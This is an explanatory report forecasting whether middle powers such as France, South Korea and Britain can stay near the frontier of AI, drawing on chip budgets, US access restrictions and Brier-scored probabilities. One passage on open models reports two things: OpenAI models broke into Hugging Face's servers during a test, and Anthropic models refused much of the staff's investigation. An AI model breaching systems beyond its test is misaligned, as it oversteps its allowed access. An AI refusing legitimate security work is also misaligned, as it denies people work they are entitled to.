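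South Korea also plans a separate frontier programme from March 2027, with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of public money. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports that 3.9 trillion won of this is for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and the rest is for training data. Participating companies must match the government's investment. The chip budget is about $290,000 per chip, seven times the price of a B300, so it presumably covers much more than the processors.

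Nvidia's 2026 chips average about four H100-equivalents each, so the Korean cluster would equal at least 40,000 H100s. That is enough for a follower's run until about autumn 2027. If Vera Rubin chips are twice as powerful as the average, the cluster would be large enough until early 2028. Under the growth assumption in the table, each doubling of computing power adds only about six months.

Korean experts doubt the plan to run both programmes. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University, quoted in Lee Gyu-lee's *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026), points out that the original contest was also meant to produce a frontier model. He wants the government to define its new goal and say how long it will take, because next year's frontier will be different.

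### Britain, Canada, Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates

Britain's difficulty is still ownership. Its fastest public AI machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 H100-generation chips, less than half the number a follower needs. The country's best AI laboratory belongs to Alphabet. Former Google DeepMind staff could change this. David Silver, who led the team behind the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left to found Ineffable Intelligence in London in early 2026. The company aims to build systems that learn mainly from their own experience, so benchmarks designed for language models may not show its progress for some time.

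Canada has its own developer, Cohere, based in Toronto. Aidan Gomez, a co-inventor of the network design behind modern language models, co-founded it in 2019. The company sells to businesses that want to run AI on their own machines, and it designed its March 2025 model, Command A, to run on only two chips. In 2024 the Canadian government promised Cohere C$240 million towards computing, which supports a useful company but is far too little to train a frontier model.

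Japan has more money to invest in AI than its domestic investment figures suggest. SoftBank led OpenAI's $40 billion funding round in March 2025, a round 36 times larger than all private investment in Japanese AI companies that year. Sakana AI, the best-known Japanese start-up, built its reputation on combining existing models instead of training very large ones. Japan's public supercomputer has about half the processing power a follower needs, so the country could close the gap in chips fairly cheaply. It would be harder to persuade a company like SoftBank to back a Japanese laboratory on the scale of its investment in OpenAI.

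India has taken a route similar to South Korea's, with fewer resources. In 2025 its government chose the start-up Sarvam AI to build a domestic model and gave it access to 4,096 H100s. Sarvam's first release that year was a Mistral model that it had trained further, and in February 2026 it presented a 105-billion-parameter model that it had trained from scratch. Sarvam has shown that it can carry out a full training run, but it had less than a third of the chips a follower would need.

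The United Arab Emirates could afford the chips more easily than the other four. In 2025 G42 agreed to build a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI, with enough electricity for about five frontier runs at once, not counting cooling. But an American company will decide how to use that capacity. K2 Think, a reasoning model that G42 and a state university in Abu Dhabi released in September 2025, is based on Alibaba's Qwen, so it counts as Chinese under the rule for open-weight models.

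### The restrictions of June 2026

All seven countries rely on American models for at least some of their most demanding work. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, but its other models stayed available (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order in a letter (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

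The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic believed that officials had heard of a way around Fable's safeguards, and said the method had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

Being an American ally made no difference. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) notes that less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had announced it was extending Mythos access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. The British government's AI testers had helped check Fable's safeguards before its release.

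According to *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and shared their names with officials. The Next Web cites a report that the government was approving access customer by customer. The Foundation for American Innovation wrote in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that only a few American companies appeared to be able to use the model.

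The restrictions did not last long. Anthropic announced on 30 June that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls, and said it would begin restoring access the next day (Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models*, 2026). The government later dropped the limits on GPT-5.6 as well, but it kept the power to impose such restrictions again. In August it reportedly completed a framework for reviewing new models but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only.

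The direct damage was probably small, since customers lost two new models for less than three weeks and could still use older ones. A domestic data centre would not have helped them, because Anthropic does not let customers run its models themselves. The episode did not change any country's capability lag. Its main effect on a forecast is political, because it gave governments and companies a reason to pay for alternatives that are more expensive or less capable. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice-president of science, told Nolan that business continuity was now the top request from customers in regulated industries. Stock has a commercial interest in saying so, but the South Korean government also cited cybersecurity threats as a reason for its frontier programme.

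### Domestic models, open models, chokepoints and adoption

Training a domestic model gives a country the most control, because no foreign government can switch it off. Engineers also learn things from a large training run that they could not learn by renting a finished model. Mistral and South Korea show that entry now costs a few billion dollars, but the price rises every year. If the model falls far behind, customers have little reason to choose it. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects Korean companies and public bodies to abandon the contest's models if the frontier programme produces a better one. They could just as easily switch to an American model.

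Building on someone else's open-weight model costs far less, as Sarvam's first release showed. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Open-weight models can also do work that closed ones refuse. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the servers of the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. Hugging Face's staff tried to investigate with Anthropic's models, but those models refused much of the work, so the staff switched to an open-weight model from Z.ai.

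This strategy's weakness is that a country still depends on a foreign developer for the next version. Stock suggests China might restrict exports of its models, and someone could alter a model to leak a company's secrets. Mistral would benefit if customers believed him, but both risks are plausible. Mistral's own licence for Large 4 requires any company that offers the model as a service to make a separate commercial agreement. This strategy also leaves a country outside the twelve-month limit.

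A country can also hold a chokepoint, a position in the supply chain that others cannot easily replace. The Netherlands has one in ASML's lithography machines, South Korea in high-bandwidth memory, and Japan in several chipmaking materials. Winter-Levy and colleagues consider this leverage valuable in almost every future they examine, and most valuable if AI progresses quickly and the best models are hard to copy. The United States would then have the strongest reasons to restrict access, and a country it depended on would have something to bargain with.

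The June order counts against this argument, because Dutch, South Korean and Japanese users lost access along with everyone else. Their governments may still be able to bargain for better treatment next time, but cutting off chip supplies would hurt their own best companies and might provoke retaliation. Chokepoints also take decades to create. Taiwan began investing in semiconductors long before anyone knew how much AI would need them, and a country starting now would have to guess which part will be scarce in the 2040s.

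Song and colleagues at the Tony Blair Institute argue that most countries would gain more from using AI widely than from trying to train the best models. They recommend that governments negotiate access to frontier models, combine public demand so that suppliers take them seriously, and build smaller models for local needs. They also recommend keeping enough computing capacity at home for critical services such as health care and defence. Most of the cost is in training people and reorganising public services, which Jeffrey Ding's work suggests would be worth doing anyway.

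This is probably the best advice for a country that wants to become richer. Its weak point is "secure access", since no contract with Anthropic could have protected a foreign customer from the Commerce Department. In January 2026, Song and colleagues were already advising countries to have a fallback in case they lost access. That part of their advice looks more important after June, and the obvious way to follow it is to run an open-weight model on domestic chips.

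### A joint laboratory

Several countries could also fund a frontier laboratory together. European governments have agreed to try, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. Their European Future AI Lab will be a joint venture with private companies. It has initial funding of over €1 billion and should start work in the second quarter of 2027.

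*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) calls for a partnership of "bridge powers", meaning mid-sized economies between the American and Chinese camps. The Paris Peace Forum, which published it, says these countries could develop competitive frontier models if they pooled their compute, talent and data. An October 2025 opinion article in the Taipei Times proposed an "Airbus for AI" that would train open-source base models and give them away as a public utility.

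The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* gives the most detailed plan for such a body. EU countries would start it with trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. The member governments would keep final control, and two boards of experts would check that the work kept to its goals. A form of public-private partnership that already exists in EU law could provide the legal basis. An earlier report from the centre, *CERN for AI*, had concluded that competing in general-purpose models costs too much for any single European country.

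Some shared European projects have succeeded, though slowly. Twelve countries founded the physics laboratory CERN in the 1950s. Science|Business credits much of its success to a binding treaty and pooled resources, and says the European Commission's AI plans fall far short of this. Airbus began in 1970 but did not deliver more airliners than Boeing until 2003. The joint European weather forecasting centre is the closest precedent for frontier AI, because it also needed scarce specialists and very fast computers. It issued its first regular forecasts in 1979, four years after its treaty took effect, and later overtook the American weather service.

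Joint projects in computing have done worse. In 1973 the French computer maker CII, Germany's Siemens and Philips of the Netherlands formed Unidata to compete with IBM. Unidata collapsed two years later, when France merged CII with a company partly owned by the American firm Honeywell. In 2005 France and Germany announced Quaero, a search engine to rival Google, but Germany withdrew the following year to run its own project. In both cases a government left as soon as it preferred a national alternative, and a treaty like CERN's makes leaving harder.

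Taking as long as these projects did would be a serious problem for an AI lab. If the European lab needed four years to produce its first good model, as the weather centre did to produce its first forecasts, it would be competing with the models of 2031. Its budget also looks small. At $2 per chip-hour, renting enough chips for a follower's 90-day run would cost about $230 million in late 2027 and $940 million in late 2028. The 2028 cost would use up most of the initial €1 billion.

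Europe has enough chips for a single attempt, however. Germany's public supercomputer Jupiter has 24,000 Nvidia chips of the H100 generation, nearly twice what a follower needs in late 2026. Many research groups share it, and no single organisation has the authority to take it over for three months, the staff to run the training and a reason to do it again the next year. A joint laboratory would add most by becoming that organisation, and would not solve the problem if it mainly divided research grants among its members.

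In a sense, a coalition has already formed around Mistral, whose shareholders include ASML, Samsung, Nvidia, a French state bank, the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg and the EU's fund. These investors do not have to agree on where to put each research team, and Mistral already has a model and a working cluster. Governments that want a European frontier developer might get one sooner by reserving Jupiter for Mistral and buying its models than by founding a competitor. The drawback is that taxpayers would be backing a private company that American investors partly own.

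### Whether a middle power could reach the frontier

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI on its own, but that a group of them can keep meaningful choice. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes growing interest in cooperation and argues that Britain should encourage it. Keeping a choice is a more modest aim than building a frontier model, and countries could achieve it by sharing open-weight models or negotiating as a group with American suppliers.

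Leicht, in *The Moonshot*, thinks such half-measures will fail if the frontier matters as much as it now seems to and the United States remains unpredictable. In that case, a country that wants real independence has to compete directly, and he calls anything less "sovereignty theatre". But he also says middle powers have failed for years to get close to the frontier, and that even rich companies see no profit in being second-best. Elon Musk's xAI, for example, now rents out its compute to Anthropic. If that is right, a government would have to fund its laboratory indefinitely.

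More hopeful observers expect either a coalition or a technical change to improve the odds. Mistral's Large 4 gives some support to the idea of a technical change, since it came close to the best Chinese open-weight models in coding with a training run about 4 percent of the estimated size of a frontier run. A new training method that needed much less compute would help France, Britain and Canada, which have good researchers but few chips. The leaders could adopt it too, so a middle power would benefit most if the method stopped improving with more compute, but nothing in the progress of 2026 suggests that this will happen.

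Much of this disagreement comes from using different standards. As Brookings says, no single middle power can currently match the best American model. Staying within twelve months of it is easier, and France may have just done so with 3,800 chips. To do so again in late 2027, Mistral would need a cluster more than five times as large, and by late 2028, more than twenty times as large.

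## Building and scoring a forecast for each country

Nobody knows whether Mistral will find the money for a cluster twenty times as large, so a forecast for France has to be a probability, as does a forecast for any other country, even the United States. A probability is only useful if people can later agree on whether the event happened, and they could not agree on this for at least one well-known prediction about Chinese AI.

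### Writing a question that has an answer

In 2025, the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, predicted that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the American-dominated frontier on a major leaderboard. The report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* explained that the result had to cover broad capability and that "a narrow subtask win does not clear the bar". Yet in October 2026, its *AI predictions for 2027* counted the 2025 prediction as correct because Kimi K3 had come first on a leaderboard for web development.

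The choice of measure matters as much as the wording. Stanford HAI concluded that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", citing ratings from Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers. In March 2026 Anthropic's best model had 1,503 points and Alibaba's had 1,449, a gap that means voters prefer the stronger model about 58 percent of the time. On Epoch AI's index, by contrast, every frontier model from 2023 onwards was American. Results also depend on who picks the tests. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks published by Kimi's developer, Moonshot, but beat Claude Fable 5 on only 12.

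The question should name countries rather than a class of countries. The Foundation for American Innovation defines middle powers as capable nations "without frontier AI development capability". A forecast that no middle power will have a frontier model can't be wrong under that definition, because any country that developed one would stop being a middle power.

A usable question is therefore:

> Will the country go from 31 March 2027 to 31 December 2029 without missing the twelve-month limit at two consecutive quarter-ends, according to the Epoch Capabilities Index as published on 31 March 2030?

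The forecaster should also name a substitute, such as CAISI's estimates, in case Epoch AI stops publishing the index. A country that misses the limit in both March and June 2027 has already failed, even if it builds an excellent model in 2028. The forecaster can include such newcomers with an easier second question, whether the country meets the limit at any of the twelve quarter-ends.

### From persistence to a first estimate

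The persistence rule gives a yes or no, so it needs converting into a probability. The chip industry offers a rough guide. The United States and Japan swapped the lead twice between 1980 and 2000, but neither fell below second place. Those twenty years contain six full three-year periods, which gave the two countries twelve chances to drop out between them. Laplace's rule of succession adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to a record, so that a short run of successes never implies certainty:

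chance of dropping out = (0 + 1) / (12 + 2) ≈ 7 percent.

The United States and China would both start at about 93 percent. The true figure could easily be lower, since second place in chip sales is not the same as staying within twelve months of the frontier. A country now outside the twelve-month limit should start at a few percent.

The next step is to consider the country's weakest input, which for China is compute. BCG, which compares countries on 19 variables, finds that China has continued to close the gap in compute. Epoch AI's customs-based figures show the American share rising in the first half of 2026 instead, and they deserve more weight because they track the chips themselves. By late 2029, a follower may need over six times the compute that Epoch AI expects at Huawei's Horinger site in early 2028. That is a good reason to set the forecast for China well below 93 percent.

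The third step is to check whether a firm in the country already combines the inputs. This raises China's score and lowers Britain's. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American firms with a changing group of dozens of Chinese firms. "Dozens" is a generous count if it means firms that could match last year's best model, but China does have several that can train large models.

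Finally, the forecaster adjusts for foreign restrictions. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese laboratories, argues that they have kept up by exploiting loopholes in export controls and by distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers. If so, tighter enforcement would lengthen China's lag. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says the lag could reach nine months, partly because of a crackdown on distillation. China would still pass with a nine-month lag, but with little room for a delayed release.

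Allies face restrictions too. According to Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, the US government cited limited compute as well as security when it intervened in Anthropic's plan to widen access to Mythos. A US chip shortage could therefore reduce foreign customers' access even when relations are good.

### China, step by step

The table applies these adjustments to China, using illustrative probabilities. The middle columns show how the probability of each step depends on whether the earlier steps hold.

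| Step, 2027–29 | If all earlier steps hold | If any earlier step fails | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps access to enough compute | 80% | – | 80% |
| Keeps financing | 97% | 60% | 90% |
| Keeps an integrating firm | 98% | 70% | 92% |
| Stays within the lag | 90% | 15% | 72% |

The chance that all four steps go well is

0.80 × 0.97 × 0.98 × 0.90 ≈ 0.68.

China might also stay within the limit after one of the earlier steps fails, perhaps because its researchers find a much cheaper training method. This possibility adds about 4 percentage points, bringing the final forecast to 72 percent.

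A careless forecaster might ask four specialists for the overall chance of each step and multiply their answers:

0.80 × 0.90 × 0.92 × 0.72 ≈ 0.48.

Each specialist has already accounted for a chip shortage, so this counts the same risk several times. The steps tend to succeed or fail together because investors will fund a laboratory that has chips and may withdraw from one that doesn't.

Assuming that firms fail independently can also make a country look too safe. Suppose four Chinese firms each have a 30 percent chance of falling outside the limit. If these outcomes were independent, the probability that all four fall outside it would be 0.3⁴, or 0.8 percent. But if there is a 20 percent chance of a chip shortage that stops them all, that probability is at least 20 percent. Having many firms therefore protects China much better against bad management at individual firms than against export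 controls, which can affect them all at once.

### The Brier score

The Brier score measures how far a probability was from what happened. If p is the forecast and o is the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, the score for one forecast is

(p − o)².

Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. Suppose someone gives China 70 percent and France 10 percent. If China succeeds and France fails, the average score is

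((0.7 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)²) / 2 = (0.09 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.05.

A strict persistence forecaster, who gives China a 100 percent chance and France 0 percent, would score a perfect 0 if China sustained frontier AI and France did not. If both countries failed, the strict forecaster would score 0.50 and the more cautious one 0.25.

It takes a surprising number of forecasts to tell skill from luck. Suppose countries like China really have a 70 percent chance. A structural forecaster says 70 percent and a persistence forecaster says 90. The persistence forecaster scores better by 0.08 whenever a country succeeds, and the structural forecaster scores better by 0.32 whenever one fails. On average the structural forecaster gains

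0.3 × 0.32 − 0.7 × 0.08 = 0.04

per forecast, but individual results vary around this average with a standard deviation of about 0.183. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, we would need about

(2.8 × 0.183 / 0.04)² ≈ 164 forecasts.

With nine countries and a new forecast every three years, that would take about 55 years. This estimate is probably too low, because it assumes that the countries' results are independent and that all nine are as uncertain as China. Any sensible method gives India or Canada a very low chance of sustaining frontier AI.

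Long-range forecasters often have to wait years for results. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues began collecting the forecasts for *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* in 1988 and analysed them in 2022–23. Besides scoring the lag in months, forecasters can borrow a method from *Future Indices*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET broke each long-range scenario into near-term measures, asked a crowd to forecast them, and compared the answers with past trends. For China, such measures could include Huawei's output of chips with Chinese memory in 2027. Forecasters can use these measures to see early that a forecast is going wrong, but they can't prove that they chose the right measures.

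### Forecasts that people have already made

In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *In the next 12 months, will a Large Language Model built by* (2024), 88 people forecast whether a Chinese model would enter Arena's overall top three within a year. They gave it a 30 percent chance. DeepSeek's R1 reached the top three in January 2025, less than four months after the question opened.

Other questions were about who would be first. Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2025) set a date in May 2026. The prediction market Polymarket had a similar question for the end of June. In May, Orrery, a site that displays Polymarket's prices, showed a 2 percent chance for China. According to the State of AI Report, no Chinese model had reached first place overall by July, so China was not first on either date.

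| Question | Source | Forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese model in the top three by October 2025 | RAND Forecasting Initiative | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Firm outside four named American ones first, September 2025 | Good Judgment Open | 1% | No | 0.0001 |
| Firm outside five named American ones first, November 2025 | Good Judgment Open | 0% | No | 0 |
| Chinese firm first, May 2026 | Good Judgment Open | 6% | No | 0.003 |
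| Chinese firm first by end of June 2026 | Orrery | 2% | No | 0.0004 |

These forecasts average a score of 0.10. A persistence forecaster who gave every change a probability of zero would have averaged 0.20, but the whole difference comes from DeepSeek's arrival in the top three. Both approaches scored almost perfectly on who would be first. The newcomer was harder to foresee, as it was with South Korea's memory chips.

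The State of AI Report has a longer record, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses since 2018. Its predictions carry no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them, and a 48 percent hit rate may be good or bad depending on how likely the predicted events were. The report predicted that "AI neutrality" would become a foreign-policy doctrine as some countries failed to develop their own AI, and later scored that prediction as a miss.

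Several other forecasts are still open. *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), by the security intelligence company Recorded Future, judged that China was unlikely to surpass the United States in a lasting way by 2030, and so far that forecast looks likely to hold. Its estimate that Chinese models were three to six months behind was a little optimistic about China, because the shortest gap Epoch AI measured between 2023 and 2025 was four months. In Metaculus' *How many months after a Western actor trains a 1e26 FLOP model* (2023), 14 forecasters expected China to complete a training run of that size 11.6 months after the West. That is longer than China's average capability lag, which would make sense if Chinese laboratories get more out of less compute.

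The most useful open forecast is Sentinel's, which gave a 73 percent chance that a Chinese model would score at least 160 on Epoch AI's index by March 2027. China needs 174 by November 2027. If its best model just reached 160 at the end of March, it would have to gain 14 points in a little over seven months, about as fast as the American frontier moved in 2026. Sentinel also identifies chips as the possible obstacle.

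Analysts often publish the gap as a percentage rather than in months. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 9 percent in May 2026 and 6 percent in June, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3 percent in October. These figures suggest that Chinese models improved over the summer, but they don't show how many months behind the US those models are.

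### Four scenarios for speed and distance

Winter-Levy and colleagues built their scenarios for middle powers by varying the speed of frontier progress and the "frontier premium", which is the gap between the best models and open-weight or other cheap alternatives.

The frontier's rate of progress and the lead of closed models over open-weight ones can both be measured roughly. Epoch AI found that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models of September 2024, compared with 6 for models without that kind of training. In the year to November 2026, the record rose faster still, by about 24 points. Epoch AI also calculated that open-weight models released since January 2026 trailed closed ones by an average of eight points, or only four months. At the earlier rate of 14 points a year, a gap of eight points would have been about seven months.

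The probabilities below are illustrative and refer to sustaining frontier AI through 2029.

| Progress | Premium | Weight | China | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Large | 35% | 50% | 1% |
| Fast | Small | 30% | 80% | 8% |
| Slow | Large | 10% | 70% | 5% |
| Slow | Small | 25% | 92% | 20% |

Winter-Levy and colleagues call the world of fast progress and a large premium "Chokepoint World". In it, leading laboratories prevent distillation and protect their methods, while the United States keeps its lead in chips through export controls, so the gap with China grows quickly. China's chance in the table is still 50 percent because a gap can matter commercially while staying under twelve months. France does best when progress is slow and the premium is small, because Mistral's money would then last for more training runs.

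Multiplying each probability by its weight and adding the results gives China 72 percent and France 8 percent. China's figure matches the step-by-step estimate, but the match doesn't confirm either figure because both rest on the same judgements. The scenarios also explain less about China than they seem to, because most leading open-weight models are Chinese, so anyone who assumes a large premium has already assumed much of China's failure.

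Winter-Levy and colleagues note that the variables are linked, because progress that depends on more compute may be fast and favour the leading country. Fast progress with a large premium therefore has much more weight here than slow progress with a large premium.

### If AI speeds up its own development

AI that accelerates AI research could make the gap permanent. RAND, an American research organisation, modelled rival blocs by how advanced their AI was, how widely they used it, and how much hardware and capital they had. In some cases the followers caught up with the leader, but in others the leader's better AI or wider use helped it improve faster, until neither policy nor competition could close the gap.

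A simple calculation shows how quickly this could affect China. Suppose the frontier rises by 24 points a year and a follower starts six months, or 12 points, behind. If the follower also improves by 24 points a year, it stays six months behind. If it manages only 14 points, the gap widens by ten points a year and passes twelve months after

(24 − 12) / (24 − 14) = 1.2 years.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether AI self-improvement is already helping mainly the leaders. Progress on the index sped up, and Anthropic says developers increasingly use AI to help train new models. But the open-weight lag averaged four months, shorter than China's seven-month average for 2023–25, when followers should have been falling further behind if self-improvement mainly helped the leaders. They may still fall behind, because a laboratory can use its best model internally for months before releasing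 it. Tuning to public benchmarks may also make open-weight models look more capable than they are.

Experts also disagree about how far the process will go. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey designed around the possibility that AI-driven research will cause an explosion of capabilities, which some experts expect. A clearer sign would be an autonomous AI team beating human-led model research given equal time and compute, which the State of AI Report predicts for 2027. Even then, a country forecast would depend on whether Chinese laboratories could run equally good AI teams on fewer chips.

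If the weight of the scenario with fast progress and a large premium rises from 35 to 55 percent, and the other weights shrink in proportion, China's chance falls from 72 to 65 percent. If the leaders' gains also build on one another, reducing China's chance in that scenario from 50 to 25 percent, its overall chance falls to 51 percent.

### Probabilities for nine countries

The ranges in the final table are this reference's judgement as of December 2026. China's range is wide because of the possible acceleration, and France's is wide because nobody knows how Large 4 will score on Epoch AI's index or when its successor will appear. Most other countries have almost no chance of sustaining frontier AI through 2029, because they would need a suitable model by mid-2027. South Korea's frontier programme doesn't start until March 2027, so the country is more likely to meet the limit once than to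 sustain frontier AI.

The United Arab Emirates scores low despite its wealth because its access to chips depends on American approval. Chatham House warns that a junior partner has few options if the superpower's priorities change. One large investment in a domestic laboratory would justify quickly revising the forecast for Japan or Britain.

If we take the midpoint of each range and add up the chances that each of the seven countries below China meets the limit at least once, we get about 0.7. We should therefore expect fewer than one of them to meet it, even briefly. Unlike multiplying the steps, adding these chances doesn't require the countries' results to be independent.

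| Country | Meets the limit at least once, 2027–29 | Sustains frontier AI, 2027–29 | Deciding factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | over 99% | 96–99% | Whether another country could move more than a year ahead |
| China | 97–99% | 50–80% | Enough chips for the training runs of 2028 and 2029 |
| France | 25–50% | 3–12% | Whether Mistral can pay for a much larger cluster by 2028 |
| South Korea | 8–20% | under 2% | Whether its frontier programme produces a model by early 2028 |
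| Britain | 4–10% | under 1% | Whether former Google DeepMind staff build a large British-owned developer |
| United Arab Emirates | 3–8% | under 1% | Its own research team, and American permission to use enough chips |
| Japan | 3–8% | under 1% | Whether SoftBank or a similar investor backs a domestic laboratory |
| Canada | 1–4% | under 1% | Capital for Cohere, and a decision to spend it on frontier models |
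| India | 1–3% | under 1% | Chips and experienced researchers for Sarvam or a successor |
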